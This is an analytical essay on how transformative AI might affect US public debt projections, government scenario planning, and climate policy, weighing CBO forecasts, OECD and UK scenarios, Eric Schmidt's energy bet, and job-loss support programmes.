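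Dynan and colleagues calculated that if AI added another half a point a year to productivity growth for thirty years, debt in 2056 would be 136% of output instead of 175%. Of that 39-point difference, 30 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from tax revenue growing faster than it. A retired person's pension, for example, rises with prices but not with wages, and the method also allows spending on defence and schools to shrink relative to the economy. Congress has kept most spending outside the big pension and health programmes roughly stable as a share of output for decades. If it continues to do so, much of the improvement will disappear.

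In their most drastic scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to growth, employment falls by 6%, and owners of capital receive all the extra income. Adding that point to CBO's growth rate for the coming decade gives 2.8% a year, far below the 30% in some economists' models of AGI.

### What a thirty-year figure can mean

CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, and a small chance of an enormous change has little effect on a middle estimate. The agency sees a two-thirds chance that economic growth, before subtracting inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036. Suppose this range follows a bell curve and is right for a world without transformative AI, and that growth with transformative AI would be far above it. A 10% chance of transformative AI arriving in time to matter would then raise the middle outcome only from 3.9% to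 about 4.1%. A 30% chance would raise it to about 4.6%, and with a chance above 50%, the middle outcome would itself be a transformed economy.

CBO's practice is therefore reasonable over ten years for anyone who thinks an early transformation unlikely. It is harder to defend over thirty, since many forecasters now expect AGI well before 2056, although AGI might not speed up growth much. The 175% is best read as a projection of the debt if Congress leaves the law alone and AI has only a modest effect. Nobody expects Congress to leave the law alone for thirty years, but such projections are still useful because, as Gale and Auerbach (2026) point out, they show where the budget is heading under stated assumptions. CBO states its assumption about the law clearly. It also lists AI among its key uncertainties, but a reader cannot tell how large an effect from AI the 2056 figure assumes.

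A good reason to leave AGI out of the main projection is that Congress uses the projection to find out what a bill will cost. CBO estimates, for instance, that the 2025 tax and spending act adds $4.7 trillion to deficits. If the agency raised its growth forecast whenever a company released an impressive model, members of Congress would find it hard to tell whether a bill had become cheaper or the forecasters had become more hopeful. A party that wanted to cut taxes would also have good reason to press for a higher estimate of AI's effect on growth. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015 and is one of Dynan's co-authors, told The Center Square that he would now assume a bigger boost from AI but did not think anybody could know the real figure.

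The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can keep its baseline and still publish other cases beside it. In 2025 it published one with an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth, which would have held debt at 113% of output, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). A case with transformative AI would be much rougher, but CBO could use it to warn Congress about problems that don't appear when growth is only slightly higher. The federal government raises most of its money by taxing wages. If machines did most of the work, it could run short of revenue even in a very rich country, unless it taxed capital more.

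### Official scenarios that include something like AGI

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four courses that AI might take, from stalled to accelerated progress. The fastest comes closest to AGI. The report partly avoids the dispute over how to define AGI by using the OECD's own indicators, which rate AI on five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and handling objects. A transport ministry can then consider what it would do if machines became as good as people at some of these abilities but not others, without deciding whether to call the result AGI.

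Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published five scenarios for AI in 2030. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slower progress than expected to a takeoff with large economic effects. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* explains that the scenarios are not predictions and that the office wants the whole government to use them as a shared baseline. This would be an improvement, because if the education ministry plans for AI that stalls while the treasury plans for AI that takes off, the ministry may train teachers whom the treasury does not plan to fund.

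Both exercises stop in 2030. Even if AGI arrived that year, most of its effects on taxes, pensions and power stations would come later. CBO has published no figure for AI in those later decades, though it does cover them. A treasury could fill the gap by starting from the fastest scenario and working out several budgets for the following twenty years.

### Schmidt's bet

At an AI summit in October 2024, Schmidt argued that countries would miss their climate goals anyway, because they were "not organized to do it", and that AI's demand for energy would far exceed whatever people saved. ITPro reports that he concluded, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* also quotes him as saying "we're not going to get there through conservation". In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate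 Change*, Marcus objected that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. That stake is a reason to check his claims carefully, and figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) help to test some of them.

| Measure | IEA figure |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres | 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, rising to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | Triples to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030 |
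| Emissions from data centres' electricity | Could double by 2035, but stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total |
| Emissions that existing AI applications could save | About 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, if firms adopt them widely |

The electricity figures are from Enlit World's coverage of the IEA's 2026 study, and the third row is from the IEA itself. The last row is an estimate from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* and covers uses such as running power stations more efficiently and heating buildings only when someone is in them.

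These numbers don't support Schmidt's claim that AI's needs will swamp everything else. About 97% of the world's electricity will still go to other users in 2030, and most of the energy sector's emissions will come from them or from burning fuel directly. The projections follow present trends, though, and an economy transformed by AGI might need far more power. The IEA says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that equipment shortages make a faster rise less likely in the near term, but that demand after 2030 could exceed its current projections.

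The possible savings are several times larger than the data centres' own emissions, which favours using AI. But they come from tools that already exist, so they do not depend on AGI. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is struggling to install these tools, while electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. A cut of 5% is also a small part of what net-zero targets require, so Schmidt's bet must be on inventions that do not exist yet.

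It could still be a good bet. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, and people with no interest in climate policy bought them to save money. If AI cut the prices of batteries, steel and fertiliser as much, it would avoid the problem Schmidt complained about, since countries need much less organising to adopt something cheap. Brandt and Lesser (2023) argued that supporting AI with good policy might be among the most effective climate actions available. Brandt is Google's sustainability chief and Lesser chairs a consulting firm, so they too have an interest in the answer, but research is the kind of work AI has lately done best.

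Even so, a good chance of cheap clean energy is a poor reason to delay. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so a tonne emitted while waiting still warms the planet after the invention arrives. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly as it does now, and that steady cuts with ordinary technology would bring this to zero in 24 years. Suppose also that AI might, from 2036, allow cuts fast enough to go from 40 billion tonnes to zero in ten years. Total emissions from 2026 onwards would then be:

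| Plan | AI speeds up cuts from 2036 | AI does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting in 2026 | 385 billion tonnes | 480 billion tonnes |
| Wait until 2036 | 600 billion tonnes | 880 billion tonnes |

Starting now lowers emissions in both columns. Climate scientists estimate that each extra trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so waiting adds about 0.1°C if AI delivers and nearly 0.2°C if it doesn't. The search for a new drug, by contrast, can partly wait for better AI without making the disease worse. Later emissions cuts may be much cheaper, which is a fair argument for putting off the most expensive ones, such as replacing jet fuel, but not for putting off insulation that pays for itself.

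Schmidt also treats two separate choices as one, although a government can let companies build data centres and keep closing coal plants. A country that narrowly misses its target will do less damage than one that gives up.

### How a promise can delay action

Delaying emissions cuts would do less damage if a future machine could take the carbon dioxide back out of the air. Climate policy has relied on such hopes before. In "The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets", a 2020 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson of Lancaster University divide the history of climate targets into five phases. Governments first aimed to stabilise the climate, then to cut emissions by a percentage, then to limit the concentration of greenhouse gases, then to keep within a total budget of emissions, and finally to limit the rise in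 temperature. The promised technologies changed too, from nuclear power and greater efficiency to capturing carbon at power stations and removing it from the air. McLaren and Markusson argue that these promises helped politicians put off cuts, and that many stayed in the models used to advise governments after the technology had fallen short.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Many models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. Suppose a modeller assumes that machines will remove carbon for $200 a tonne in 2060. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $200 in 34 years counts as only about $38 today. The cheapest plan then leaves out any cut that costs more than $38 a tonne now and removes the carbon later instead. A minister sees that the target is still within reach and approves a slower programme. The minister will probably have retired by the time the machines are due, and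 if they don't work, the carbon will already be in the air.

The claim that promises of future technology delayed emissions cuts is an interpretation of history. Without those promises, cuts might have been just as slow, because voters disliked fuel taxes and coal companies lobbied. Some hopes also came true, since solar power became cheap faster than most modellers expected. But the claim is plausible, and the effect is strongest when the promised technology is far away and vaguely defined, as AGI often is.

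The evidence that AI is delaying climate action in this way is thin. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts the optimism of Schmidt and of Sam Altman, who wrote that AI would help with "fixing the climate", with emissions that had risen by 48% at Google and 29% at Microsoft. Those increases reflect the building and running of data centres, and don't show that anyone did less elsewhere because they expected AI to help. Similarly, a utility that keeps a coal plant open to supply a data centre is responding to demand for electricity rather than to the hope that AI will help the climate. Better evidence that politicians have used the excuse Schmidt gave them would be a government that weakened a target and gave future AI as its reason, or an official model that assumed inventions by AI in place of present cuts.

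Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis", as Fortune (2026) reports. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0% a year, against the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) 1.8%. After ten years, that would make the economy about 12% larger than CBO expects, whereas CBO's own allowance for AI makes it 1% larger. AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's reasoning, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). The administration projects that faster growth, tariffs and lower interest rates will together halve the deficit in ten years.

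If AI is the reason for that number, an official projection already relies on a promised technology and makes painful decisions look less urgent. But Donald Trump's first budget, in 2017, also assumed that growth would reach 3%, years before ChatGPT, so AI may be a new argument for an old forecast. Elmendorf says he has seen no sign that Congress is grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, and Congress was putting off decisions about debt long before anyone suggested that AI would pay it off.

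Even a productivity boom might not stabilise US public debt. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation boom could reduce yearly deficits from about 6% of output to 2%, but that effects particular to AI could undo more than half of the gain. If AI helps people live longer, they will draw their pensions for longer, and workers who lose their jobs will need support. Interest rates might also rise, and an AI arms race could increase defence spending. Economists at Yale reached a similar result with a simple model. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt levelled off as a share of the economy only in their most optimistic scenario, which had strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

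### A plan for both futures

A government can take AGI into account without relying on it by looking for measures that are worth their cost if AI changes little and that it can expand quickly if AI changes a great deal.

Elmendorf's preferred example is help for people who lose their jobs. Until its authorisation lapsed in 2022, the federal programme Trade Adjustment Assistance gave training, help with finding work and wage support to workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. In its last full year, Congress gave it $633.6 million and it served 107,454 people, or about $5,900 for each. Elmendorf would revive it and open it to anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. Claims officers would then not have to decide whether a worker had lost a job to AI, foreign competition or bad management, which is often impossible to establish.

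If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the programme will help people who would have lost their jobs anyway. If it causes a wave of layoffs, the programme's offices, staff and rules will already exist. In the drastic scenario, about ten million fewer people would be working. Helping each of them once, at the old cost per person, would cost roughly $60 billion, or 0.2% of a year's economic output.

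Studies disagree about how much the old programme raised workers' earnings, so reviving it would carry some risk. It would also be of limited use if jobs disappeared permanently, because there would be too little work to train people for. In that case, Dynan and colleagues suggest publicly funded jobs caring for children and old people, which need little equipment and often little training. The same offices could fill those jobs, and a country with many more old people would need the care whether or not AGI arrived.
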